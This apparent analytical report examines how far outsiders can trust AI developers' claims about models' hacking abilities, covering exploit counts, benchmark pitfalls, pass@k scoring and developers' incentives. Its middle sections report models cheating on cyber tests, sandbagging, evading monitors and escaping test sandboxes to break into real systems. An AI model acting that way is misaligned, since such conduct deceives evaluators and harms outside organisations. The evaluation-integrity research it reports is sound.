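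The 304 findings (a figure from InternetUA) have the best prospect of outside confirmation, because the developers can test them and publish repairs. It is unclear how many of the flaws were new. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* that a third of them were being publicly discussed. Finding a flaw that people are already discussing still helps whoever has to repair it, but it is weaker evidence of a model's ability to discover flaws.

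The last row of the table shows how much the results depend on the target. The 948 exploits worked on typical versions of Linux with common protections switched on. Only 21 of them, about 2%, worked in the more restricted set-up that Google uses for kernelCTF, a Linux hacking contest. This difference matters for the Critical threshold, which refers to hardened systems. Still, 21 is impressive, because all kernelCTF entrants together demonstrated only 26 such exploits in the whole of 2026, according to OpenNET. A reader would probably overestimate the system from the 948 alone and underestimate it from the 2% alone.

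Published accounts differ on which model did the work. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) credits GPT-6 Cyber with helping the automated system. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, refers to an unreleased OpenAI cyber model, which fits GPT-6 Cyber just before its release. OpenNET instead names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenNET may be mistaken, but outsiders couldn't tell by examining the patches, because a patch looks much the same whichever model found the flaw.

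The stated cost is also incomplete. OpenAI put it at $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploit, and OpenNET compares this with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for a single exploit of this type. OpenAI's figure covers running the models but not the wages of the people who built the system and checked nearly a thousand exploits, so the comparison overstates the saving.

### Counts with nothing attached

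The weakest evidence is a count of flaws in software that the developer doesn't name. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, OpenAI announced 400-odd kernel flaws, at least five vulnerabilities in "a popular mobile operating system" and three critical ones in "a popular database". According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*, OpenAI did not identify the projects because it was still working with others to disclose and repair the flaws. That is a good reason to withhold the names, and the counts may well be accurate, but outsiders have no repair or public record to look for until OpenAI names the software.

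Even when a developer names the software, repairs can be slow because maintainers have limited time. Linux maintainers have described themselves as "completely overwhelmed", according to a Tom's Hardware headline. Rudra reports that newcomers to the Linux security process must now send one report and wait for someone to approve it before sending more. Real flaws could wait in such queues for months, so an unrepaired flaw on a developer's list isn't necessarily a false alarm. Some of the listed flaws may also be duplicates or mistakes, like the four false positives in curl. Until maintainers have reviewed the reports, the number of reported flaws is poor evidence of the model's accuracy.

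### Could a smaller model have found them?

Even when a flaw is real and serious, an older or cheaper model might also be able to find it. AISLE, a security startup, claims that some small open models, which anyone can download and run, can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. If so, those examples are weaker evidence of a leap in ability than they seemed.

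The main objection is that recognising a flaw is easier than finding it. Someone who already knows about a flaw can point a model at the right piece of code, which removes most of the search. In OpenAI's Linux project, the agents set aside 93% of the code at the start and still had 2.8 million lines to go through. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, links to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well but needed more "scaffolding from the prompter", meaning that the person using the model had to supply some of the skill.

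AISLE's finding could hold despite this objection if small models rarely raise false alarms. They are cheap to run, so a defender could run one over every part of a program without knowing in advance where to look. But a model that flagged all code as flawed would recognise all of Anthropic's examples and be useless in practice. A fair test would therefore also show the small models the repaired code and count how often they still reported a flaw.

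Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage is in avoiding false alarms. In its view, earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, but Mythos Preview was better at judging their severity and produced fewer false positives. This seems to be partly because it is good at building exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real.

### Failures leave nothing to publish

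Each repaired flaw is good evidence that the model found a real flaw. Even a hundred of them don't establish its success rate, because that rate also depends on failed attempts, which produce no patch, credit or CVE number.

Epoch AI ran into this problem when it counted high and critical vulnerabilities in the public records of 21 notable organisations. The counts were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners. The records don't show whether the new model was much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money.

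In a more useful comparison from OpenAI's Linux work, GPT-6 Cyber built 948 exploits and GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same research harness, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the announcement. Because both models used the same harness, better tools can't explain the whole difference. Outsiders might eventually confirm most of the 948 exploits from patches, but they could never confirm that Sol built only 166, because patches don't show which exploits a model failed to build.

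Published flaws and other artefacts can only count against a claim that a model lacks a capability. When OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber was below the Critical threshold, a longer list of repaired flaws would not have made the statement more believable. But if an outsider had used GPT-5.6 Sol to build a single critical-severity exploit in the software OpenAI had tested it on, with its standard configuration, that would have shown that OpenAI's tests had missed something.

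## What can go wrong in a private evaluation without a reader noticing?

A developer that runs its own hacking test decides which tasks to use, how long the model may work on them, how many attempts it gets, what counts as success and which results to publish. Any of these choices can make the model seem more or less capable than it is. A detailed system card discloses some of them, but if the developer publishes only a headline percentage, readers can't tell how far off it is or whether it is too high or too low.

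### Choosing the tasks

If the tasks are too easy, every strong model scores close to 100% and the test no longer distinguishes them. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to stay difficult for years now last only months. OpenAI retired its CTF tasks and another older test for this reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It also retired VulnLMP, the days-long search for flaws in real software that it had used to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical. The replacements may well be better, but readers can't tell whether Astra would have built a complete exploit in that test, which Sol never did.

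A test can also contain tasks that no model could pass. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions in CyberGym were too vague. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60–70% of the flaws in its test let an attacker run code, so a model that scores 40% may have solved about 60% of the solvable tasks.

Two evaluations can report a percentage on the same well-known benchmark after running different tests. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 CTF tasks from four hacking competitions. According to the *Cybench* page in an online index of Anthropic's results, the company runs only 35 of them because of infrastructure limits. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a paper on the cost of AI hacking, used a version with 39 tasks and let the model submit up to three answers to each.

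### Contamination

Cyber benchmarks are especially prone to contamination (test answers in a model's training data) because many use real flaws that people have already analysed in public.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of exploiting known V8 flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated the result. In the example it gave, Astra received the description of one V8 flaw and the patch that fixed it, but failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a different V8 flaw and exploited that one instead. OpenAI then built a newer set of tasks from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

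Astra did break in, and the same knowledge would help an attacker facing an old, unpatched browser, so the result has some value. But the task was meant to test whether the model could turn a particular flaw into an exploit, and the task could not show that.

Answers can also leak during the test. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found models searching the internet for walkthroughs of CTF tasks. Sometimes the leak is in the test's own files. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were right. A label in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true", and some early versions of Astra worked out from it that only one was right. OpenAI discovered this by reading transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, and somebody who saw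 only the scores could not have discovered it.

### Time, tokens and tools

Models generally get further when they can use more tokens. For *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on two cyber ranges. Each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by roughly the same amount, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%. AISI saw no plateau, so the models might have got further with even more tokens.

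A low token limit can also hide how fast models are improving. AISI estimates a "time horizon" for each model, based on how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days when each model had 2.5 million tokens, and every 40 to 50 days when each had 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the lower limit understated their abilities the most.

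The harness also affects the results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of how agent tests go wrong. In some of them, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. AISI found similar problems in 6,390 transcripts of its own tests, including faulty tools and refusals to attempt the task.

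Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. A developer that does too little of it may sincerely but wrongly report that the model can't do something. A test can also overstate what an ordinary user could get from the model if experts have spent weeks refining the harness.

### How many attempts?

Suppose a developer gives a model 16 attempts at a task and it succeeds twice. The natural score is 2/16, or 12.5%. This is pass@1, the estimated chance that a single attempt succeeds. But the developer could instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The standard estimate, for c successes in n attempts, is:

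pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) means the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. With 16 attempts, 2 successes and k = 12, there are C(16, 12) = 1,820 ways to pick 12 attempts, and C(14, 12) = 91 of them contain only failures. So pass@12 is 1 − 91/1,820, or 95%.

If two of 16 attempts succeed, a developer can correctly report a score of 12.5% (pass@1) or 95% (pass@12). At pass@12, one success in 16 gives 75%. Five successes give 100%, the same score as a model that never fails, because only 11 attempts failed and any set of 12 must include a success.

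Developers have used different values of k. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what seven developers had disclosed about their tests. For CTF tasks, Anthropic had reported pass@30 and OpenAI pass@12. Google DeepMind and Meta gave no such details, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu had reported no tests. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would score about 46% at pass@12 and 79% at pass@30.

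Epoch AI's list of cyber benchmarks and OpenAI's Astra card add more examples:

| Who ran the test | Test | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | CTF tasks | pass@12, from 16 attempts |
| OpenAI | Cyber ranges | pass@16 |
| OpenAI | CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | pass@1 |
| OpenAI | ExploitBench, for Astra | Combined progress over 5 attempts |
| Anthropic | Cybench | pass@1, from 10 or 30 attempts |
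| Anthropic | SCONE-Bench (attacks on blockchain contracts) | pass@8 |
| AISI | CTF tasks | pass@1, averaged over 5 or 10 attempts |

Either kind of measure can be appropriate, depending on the attack. An attacker who has a copy of the target software can try an exploit 12 times in private and use the one that works, so pass@12 describes that situation fairly well. On a monitored network, the first failure may raise an alarm, which makes pass@1 more relevant. A developer that wants to show its model is safe should use a large k in pass@k, because a low score then means the model failed even with many chances.

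The number of attempts allowed makes less difference for a model that nearly always succeeds. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

### Ten out of twenty

Scores from small tests are also imprecise. If a model solves 10 of 20 tasks, its score is 50%, but its true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70% (the 95% confidence interval). With 100 successes in 200 tasks, the interval narrows to between 43% and 57%. A model that fails all 20 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 16%, which matters when a developer cites such failures as evidence that its model is harmless.

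More attempts at the same 20 tasks would measure the model's ability on those tasks more precisely, but they wouldn't show how it performs on other tasks. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, but developers usually choose them deliberately.

Some widely quoted comparisons rest on very few attempts. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at its 32-step network attack, and a later version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. AISI also publishes the average number of steps completed, which uses more information from each run than a count of successes.

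### Safeguards on or off

Companies train their models to refuse many hacking requests, and evaluations normally count a refusal as a failure. A test of a model with its usual safeguards may therefore measure its tendency to refuse more than its skill. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 48% with refusals counted as failures and 63% after OpenAI adjusted for them. Open refusals are easy to spot, but Kirgis and colleagues note that models sometimes stop working on a task without explanation, which can look like inability.

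To avoid this problem, developers can test a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safety training. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported doing so in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Scores measured with the safeguards off, by contrast, overstate what an ordinary customer can do. OpenAI noted that its published cyber scores for Astra reflected special access for approved defenders, not the default configuration. Without that note, a reader might have assumed that anyone with an account could get the same results.

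### Who marks the answers?

Checking automatically whether a model found the flag in a CTF task is easy, but judging an exploit is harder, and graders both pass failed exploits and reject valid ones. In an internal version of CVE-Bench, Hamin and Edelman found that models sometimes crashed the target server by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The grader counted this as success in 4.8% of the logs.

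SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in JavaScript engines. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grader could not always trace a crash to the right source files, which limited how high a model could score. OpenAI had used that grader for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it added an AI agent to check the cause of each crash, and it reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. Kirgis and colleagues cite a similar case in which a scoring bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% less capable on a set of software tasks.

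### How often do models cheat?

A model can also pass a test without solving it, for example by looking up the flag online or reading it from the test's files. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, measured how much this affects scores. The team ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Each model attempted each task three times: once with no instruction about cheating, once with a rule against it, and once with a detailed list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. An AI judge read all 1,518 transcripts, a program searched them for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

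With no instruction, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated in 78 of the 210 passes, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks with no instruction, 18.6% with the simple rule and 8.5% with the threat.

Earlier audits found far less cheating. Hamin and Edelman reported successful cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. Part of the difference is that CAISI's percentage covers all attempts, including failed ones. Counted the same way, Kouremetis and colleagues' figure is 78 in 506, or 15%, which is still about 50 times as high.

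Much of the remaining difference comes from the models and the rules. CAISI found only four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by the other models it examined, most of which were older. Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models, gave them web search tools and, in the first condition, did not tell them to avoid published solutions. They also counted any search for the answer as cheating, even if the model didn't find it. CAISI described its figure as a lower bound.

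The 26.1% figure probably understates the models' real ability, because the results suggest that models often cheated on tasks they could have solved honestly. When the instructions forbade cheating, the share of tasks solved honestly rose to 36.0% with the simple rule and 34.4% with the threat. Claude Opus 4.8 showed this most clearly. With no instruction, it passed 19 tasks, 11 of them by cheating, but under the simple rule it solved 20 honestly. Kouremetis and colleagues describe its first score as inflated 2.4 times, yet the model was about as capable as that score implied. They also estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about 4 of the 23 tasks through chance alone, so individual results are noisy.

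These rates don't apply directly to developers' own tests, many of which run without internet access. But Kouremetis and colleagues looked at the system cards and technical reports of the four developers that publish cyber evaluations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) and found no mention of auditing the cyber results for cheating.

AISI does check. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, it used an AI monitor to search transcripts of its cyber tests for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. All five models attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* took the rates from AISI's charts:

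| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. The figures count attempts to cheat, not successes. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating has affected a published score.

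An evaluator that catches a model cheating still has to decide how to treat the affected runs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (not hacking). It tried to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. If a developer published only one of them without explaining how it had treated cheating, readers would see a number that looks precise and would not know how much it depended on that choice.

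### Failures that don't show inability

Low scores need the same scrutiny as high ones. AISI once set a cyber task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model kept looking for ways to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. If the model had given up, the run would have looked like an ordinary failure.

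Models may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would face a penalty for doing too well on physics questions, and so "should intentionally answer incorrectly". The model's written reasoning gave it away, but developers can't always count on this. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without detection. A low score from a model like Astra is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it would once have been, even when nothing in its reasoning looks suspicious. Astra's own cyber scores were very high, and this finding doesn't show that it held back on those tests.

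### Choosing what to report

After testing, the developer chooses which scores to announce. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, and the developer runs the test five times. The best of the five scores will be about 63% on average. If the developer publishes only that score, readers will overestimate the model even if every statement in the announcement is true.

Reporting the best result can be reasonable when the question is whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI did this openly for a biology test in which the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. The aim was to find the most the model could do, so the higher score was the safer one to use.

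Changes in scoring can also create apparent progress. OpenAI disclosed that between the GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra cards it had adjusted its ExploitBench scoring to match the public leaderboard more closely, and had updated the system that runs the test. Together, the changes slightly raised scores overall. A reader who compared Sol's score on the old card with Astra's on the new one would slightly overstate the improvement.

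### When the developer misunderstands its own test

Sometimes even the developer doesn't know how its test ran. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own past cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three separate incidents in 141,006 runs. In each, a Claude model reached the internet during a test built by Irregular, an outside security company, and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

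A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions stated that they had no access and Anthropic believed this too. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew until the review, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

The review was incomplete. Anthropic explained in September that the AI agent it had relied on to search the transcripts had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents. These runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious as these four.

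An error like this can raise or lower a score. An open internet connection can raise it by letting a model look up solutions. But in two of the first three incidents, the models went online to look after having trouble reaching the simulated target. If they had stopped instead, the test would have recorded a failure caused at least partly by the set-up.

Anthropic had to revise its explanation of why its models had attacked real targets, even though it had strong reasons to get this right and direct access to all the evidence. In July it wrote that the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation, and it blamed the test set-up more than the models. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting clear signs that the internet was real. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

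## Do developers gain more by overstating or understating, and what does silence tell us?

Faulty tests can mislead even a developer that wants an accurate result. Developers also have some reasons to prefer a high estimate of a model's hacking ability and others to prefer a low one.

### What an alarming claim can bring

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer selected organisations access to models that find flaws in software, so a claim that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises those programmes. In *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, Vermes (2026) gives the cynical view that the more threatening a problem the AI industry can come up with, "the more imminently it can sell its own solutions".

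Such a claim can also bring political influence. In March 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, the model's capabilities led the administration to reconsider its approach to the company, and several agencies were getting round the ban to test it. An accurate description of a strong model could have had the same effect, so this doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated.

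### What it can cost

The same announcement attracted unwelcome attention. Just Security reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting new models before release, and was fighting Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to Mythos Preview. The announcement also affected Anthropic's competitors. About a month later, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US government's testing centre, CAISI, versions of their models with few or no guardrails, according to the newsletter issue *China Thwarts Meta’s Agentic Ambition, U.S. Evaluates Upcoming Models, AI Diagnoses Mammograms*.

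Some people think warnings about AI also turn the public against the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but blamed a much older distrust of companies and governments (quoted in Willison, August 2026).

A high estimate can also trigger a developer's own safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives some idea of the consequences. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer could avoid some of these delays and extra computing by reading its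 test results leniently, and outsiders would probably never know.

A company can benefit from reporting higher capability in one model and lower capability in another. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was not yet on sale. Three days later it said that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which customers could already use, was below Critical. Both statements may have been accurate, but both suited OpenAI's business.

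### Was the Astra statement an admission against interest?

Courts in some countries give extra weight to a statement that damages the person who made it, because people rarely invent such things about themselves. The same reasoning seems to make OpenAI's account more credible, because it announced that it was pausing some work on Astra when it could have avoided the publicity by saying nothing. Hardly anyone outside the company could have known about the results.

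How much weight this deserves depends on how much the statement burdened OpenAI. The two-week training pause adds little weight, because OpenAI later said it followed the Hugging Face break-in. The burdens that clearly came from the Astra finding were smaller. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security requirements to the model. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused while staff moved them to more secure systems.

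OpenAI also had something to gain from being seen taking precautions, because it had taken a week to discover that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). It told Axios about Astra first, which suggests that it wanted coverage. But companies often brief a reporter in advance, and the briefing is weak evidence of whether the claim was true.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In the same post it said its safeguards were now sufficient for release and the model would be available "soon". A small group of testers would get the advanced hacking abilities first, and more defenders would get them later through an access programme. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August. So the finding delayed the product by some weeks, and OpenAI then included it in the launch announcement.

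The technology writer Om Malik, in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), argues that Anthropic's confessional tone is itself a claim to authority. Part of his argument rests on the name Mythos, which originally meant a story that people accept without checking. The name is weak evidence, but Malik is right that a company can gain standing by confessing. The August statement therefore deserves somewhat more belief than a boast, but less than a confession that could only have hurt OpenAI.

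### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Much of the argument about motive dates from April, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that some analysts dismissed such limited releases as marketing, although most agreed that AI hacking had reached a dangerous point.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected that Anthropic had not given false-positive rates (how often the model reported flaws that weren't real) or made clear how much people had reviewed the model's findings by hand. These omissions matter a great deal. Maintainers can act on almost all of a model's reports if 1,000 out of 1,100 are right, but if only 1,000 out of 20,000 are right, somebody has to throw out the other 19,000, and much of the skill lies in doing that. Khlaaf had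 criticised the company's motives before. When Anthropic changed its safety policy, AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quoted Khlaaf as saying that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

The AI critic Gary Marcus recommended Khlaaf's analysis and guessed that the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic said. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he quotes an unnamed friend in cybersecurity who summed up the company's message as "we have this powerful model, but you can't evaluate it yourself". The friend didn't doubt some of the results, but wanted to know the test conditions and what humans had contributed. Another friend thought it impossible to separate real concern from marketing, and saw this as a reason for government oversight.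 Marcus also wants oversight, but he credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" for holding the model back.

*Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uncritical reporting made Mythos Preview's results sound more significant than they were. It cites an exploit test in which the model fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time once Anthropic had removed two particular bugs. The post criticizes, among others, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who had described Mythos Preview in April as an AI that could break into almost any computer on Earth.

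Wiblin replied to critics of that coverage in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He withdrew the line about computers and put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at about 50%. The reply also gives reasons to believe Anthropic's claims. The company had published digital fingerprints of vulnerabilities it had not yet disclosed, so it would lose credibility if it could not later produce the vulnerabilities. Mozilla's monthly security fixes for Firefox rose from 25 in January to 423 in April. Banks, governments and software firms that knew more than the public were acting as if the claims were true, though Wiblin conceded that they might be bound by confidentiality or want to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

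The fingerprints and the Firefox fixes are the better replies because they don't depend on anyone's motives. The critics showed that readers lacked the information to judge the claim, which means readers can't tell whether the developer overstated or understated the model's abilities.

### What can a listener learn from cheap talk?

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker who has a stake in the outcome. In their model, which economists now call cheap talk, no message carries a direct penalty and the listener can't verify what the speaker says. They found that in equilibrium, when each side is responding as well as it can to the other, the speaker reveals only a range that contains the truth. Communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

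Suppose a model's hacking ability is a number between 0 and 1, and readers initially consider every value equally likely. Readers want an accurate estimate, but the developer wants them to believe a number 0.1 higher than the truth. If the developer announced exact figures, it would add 0.1, readers would learn to subtract 0.1, and the developer would have to add more. The most the developer can credibly convey is whether the ability is below or above 0.3.

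Readers who hear "low" will estimate 0.15, and those who hear "high" will estimate 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model is at 0.3 wants readers to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the two messages. A developer prefers to say "low" if its model is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, so readers can believe both messages. If developers wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, readers would learn nothing from their messages.

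"Cannot rule out Critical" is a vague range of this kind. The theory predicts vagueness from a company with mixed motives, but an honest company with a day-old result would have been vague too. OpenAI also paused some work when it made the statement, so the statement wasn't entirely cheap talk.

### When is silence bad news?

Silence can be more revealing if the speaker has evidence to show. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who may reveal or conceal data about a product but can't falsify it. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, published the same year.

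Suppose a developer has tested its model and everybody knows it has. The score is equally likely to be 90, 60 or 30, and the developer wants to seem as capable as possible.

1. If it stayed silent whatever the score, readers would estimate 60, the average. A developer with a 90 would do better by publishing.
2. Readers would then take silence to mean 60 or 30, for an average of 45. A developer with a 60 would therefore publish too.
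3. Only a developer with a 30 has no reason to publish, so readers conclude that silence means 30.

In Milgrom's general proof, a seller who can reveal everything will never accept an estimate below the truth. Buyers' estimates must be right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high. Buyers therefore learn everything relevant, because they respond to any missing information with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

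Wiblin used similar reasoning about GPT-5.5. Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was finding severe new vulnerabilities everywhere, but OpenAI hadn't said the same of GPT-5.5. Wiblin thought OpenAI would have looked for such vulnerabilities, if only for marketing, and guessed from its silence that GPT-5.5 was less impressive. But he noted that OpenAI might have had little to report because it hadn't tried very hard to find them.

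### Why silence says less about hacking

Milgrom's result assumes that revealing evidence has no downside. But publishing working exploits could help attackers, so a developer may withhold impressive results as well as poor ones. Readers can be more suspicious when a developer leaves out details that are safer to publish, such as a total score.

The result also assumes that buyers can detect when a seller is withholding information. Milgrom suggested that others study the case where buyers don't know how much data the seller has. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers are reluctant to release information that wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any information to release.

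AI developers are in a similar position when their tests may be unfinished. In the example with three scores, suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer has no result yet. A developer that scored 90 or 60 still publishes, but one that scored 30 stays silent because readers can't distinguish it from a developer that is still testing. Silence is now three times as likely to come from an unfinished test as from a score of 30, so readers estimate a silent developer's score as (3 × 60 + 30)/4 = 52.5.

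If the chance of an unfinished test falls to 10%, the estimate drops to 37.5. Silence should therefore count for more as time passes. On 7 August, OpenAI said it was still benchmarking Astra, so readers could infer little from the missing scores. It published some results on 1 September. OpenAI had less excuse for postponing the GPT-5.6-Cyber system card, since it had already concluded that the model was below Critical and presumably had results to support that.

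Silence is also hard to interpret because bad news for one audience can be good news for another. Milgrom's salesman always wants to sell more, but an AI developer may want customers to think its model is strong and regulators to think it is manageable. When scores are missing, a reader who suspects hype will assume they were low, while an official who suspects a cover-up will assume they were high. Neither can be confident without knowing which audience the developer cared about more.

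### How far should one statement move a reader?

A calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the developer's motives matter. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them for any real company.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose also that the developer would announce the ability 80% of the time if the model had it, and 20% of the time if it didn't. Among 100 such models, 30 have the ability, and the developer announces it for 24 of them. The other 70 lack it, but the developer still announces it for 14. So 24 of the 38 announcements are true, and an announcement should raise the reader's belief from 30% to 63%.

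Suppose an outside tester gets a result that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds go from 24:14 to 240:14, and the reader's belief in the claim rises to about 94%.

A developer that wanted attention might make the announcement 70% of the time even when it was false. With 24 true announcements and 49 false ones, an announcement would raise the reader's belief only to 33%. If the developer always made the announcement, the reader's belief would stay at 30%. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines this as a pooling equilibrium, in which all types of sender send the same signal. A reluctant developer, by contrast, might make the announcement 20% of the time if it were true and only 2% if it were false.

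| Developer | Belief after announcement | After announcement and outside result | After silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reluctant (20% if true, 2% if false) | 81% | 98% | 26% |
| Fairly candid (80% if true, 20% if false) | 63% | 94% | 10% |
| Attention-seeking (80% if true, 70% if false) | 33% | 83% | 22% |

The argument about admissions against interest amounts to placing OpenAI in the top row. A reluctant developer's silence hardly changes the reader's belief, because the developer would probably have stayed silent anyway. The outside result matters most for the attention-seeking developer, raising the reader's belief from 33% to 83%. Neither a news article that only repeats the announcement nor a second announcement from the same company counts as an outside result.

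OpenAI rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, below Critical, so it doesn't make this kind of statement about every model. But a Critical rating would have been far more disruptive for a model already on sale than for Astra, so those earlier ratings are only modest evidence of candour. The middle row seems a reasonable guess for the August statement, though a reader who thinks OpenAI mainly wanted to look careful after the Hugging Face break-in would choose a value closer to the bottom row.

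## How did private cyber claims fare when outsiders tested the models?

By December 2026, outsiders had tested the two models behind the year's most alarming hacking claims, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra. Their results support the companies' general claim that each model was far better at hacking than earlier ones, but give less support to some of the more specific claims. The first outside results for Mythos Preview came from a weaker version than the one customers had.

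### OpenAI's evidence of 1 September

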